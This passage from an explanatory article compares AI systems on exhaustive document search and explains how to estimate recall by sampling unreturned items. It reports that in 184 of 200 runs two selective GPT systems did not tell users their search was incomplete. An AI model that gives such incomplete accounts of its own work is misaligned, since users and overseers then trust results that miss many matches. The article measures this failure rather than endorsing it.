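Claude Opus 5.5 had the best F1, at 64.4 per cent. When the three stronger systems had only 100 documents to sort, half of which were matches, their F1 was about 93 to 94 per cent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that searching is much harder than judging single documents. But as with the faithfulness detectors, part of the gap in F1 arises because matches are rarer in the search. A system that recognised 94 per cent of matches and wrongly accepted 6 per cent of other documents would have an F1 of 94 per cent on the balanced sample, but about 61 per cent if only one document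 in 20 matched.

Recall is better evidence of a search problem, because rare matches alone do not lower it. The two GPT systems that searched selectively had recall of 80 and 84 per cent on a tenth of each collection, but only 48 and 53 per cent on the whole. These systems read a few documents, wrote rules to find similar ones, and ran the rules on the rest. In one task, GPT-6.1-Sol had to find computer programs that a contest had rejected. It tested programs on the contest's sample inputs, but 221 of the 305 rejected programs passed those tests and failed only on hidden ones. It missed 197 of those 221.

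Claude Opus 5.5 usually divided the documents among copies of a smaller model, and its recall fell only from 84 to 81 per cent as the collections grew. On the half-size collections, it cost about 11 times as much as the cheap model that read every document, but its recall was only about one point higher.

In 184 of 200 runs by the two selective GPT systems, the final message did not tell users that the search was incomplete. In 72 of 100 runs, Claude Opus 5.5's output included a warning that its results might be incomplete, and in 27 others it mentioned some limitation.

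### Estimating recall from a sample

A benchmark's makers know all the matches because they have compiled the full list, which *Ko-WideSearch*, a Korean benchmark of this kind, calls far costlier than checking a single answer. A company can estimate recall without a full list by checking a random sample of the items its system did not return. Suppose the system returned $a$ correct items and left out $N$ others. Someone reads $n$ of those at random and finds $m$ matches. The estimate is

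$$\text{estimated recall} = \frac{a}{a + N \times m/n}$$

Checking a sample of the unreturned items takes little reading when a search has missed a lot. In one *MExAS* task, GPT-6.1-Sol had to find every statement that contradicted its accompanying passage. It found 2,057 of about 11,600 in a collection of 290,956, a recall of 17.7 per cent. A person who read 500 of the unreturned items would expect to find about 17 contradictions, which gives an estimated recall of 17 per cent. By chance, the person might find as few as 9, for an estimate of 28 per cent, or as many as 25, for an estimate of 13 per cent. Any of these estimates would be low enough to reject the search.

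Sampling is much less useful when matches are rare. The shop's 992 unreturned messages include 12 reports of a broken zip. A sample of 100 has a 28 per cent chance of containing none of them, which would give an estimated recall of 1. One match in the sample would lower the estimate to 0.45, and two would lower it to 0.29. The owner would have to read most of the messages to get a dependable estimate.

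Showing that a good search is nearly complete takes even more work. Suppose a system returns 900 correct documents from a collection of 100,000, and a company wants to show that recall is at least 90 per cent. The system can then have missed at most 100 documents, or about one in every 1,000 that it left out. If a random sample of $n$ of the documents left out contains no matches, the missed share could still be as high as about $3/n$ at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, so the company needs a sample of about 3,000 with no matches. At a minute per document, that takes 50 hours. Even if the system had missed only 50 documents, the sample would contain at least one of them 78 per cent of the time, and the company would have to read more.

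Reviewers can find missed items faster by focusing on near misses, such as messages that mention a zip but not a fault. They also need to sample the rest, because a customer with a broken zip may have written only that the jacket "won't close".

An LLM judge could read the sample much more cheaply, but its errors matter more when matches are rare. If one document in 1,000 matches and the judge wrongly accepts 1 per cent of the others, it will flag about ten wrong documents for every real match, and the estimated recall will be far too low. A person can correct this by checking the 30 or so documents the judge flags in a sample of 3,000. Matches the judge overlooks would still be missing from the estimate, making recall look higher than it is.
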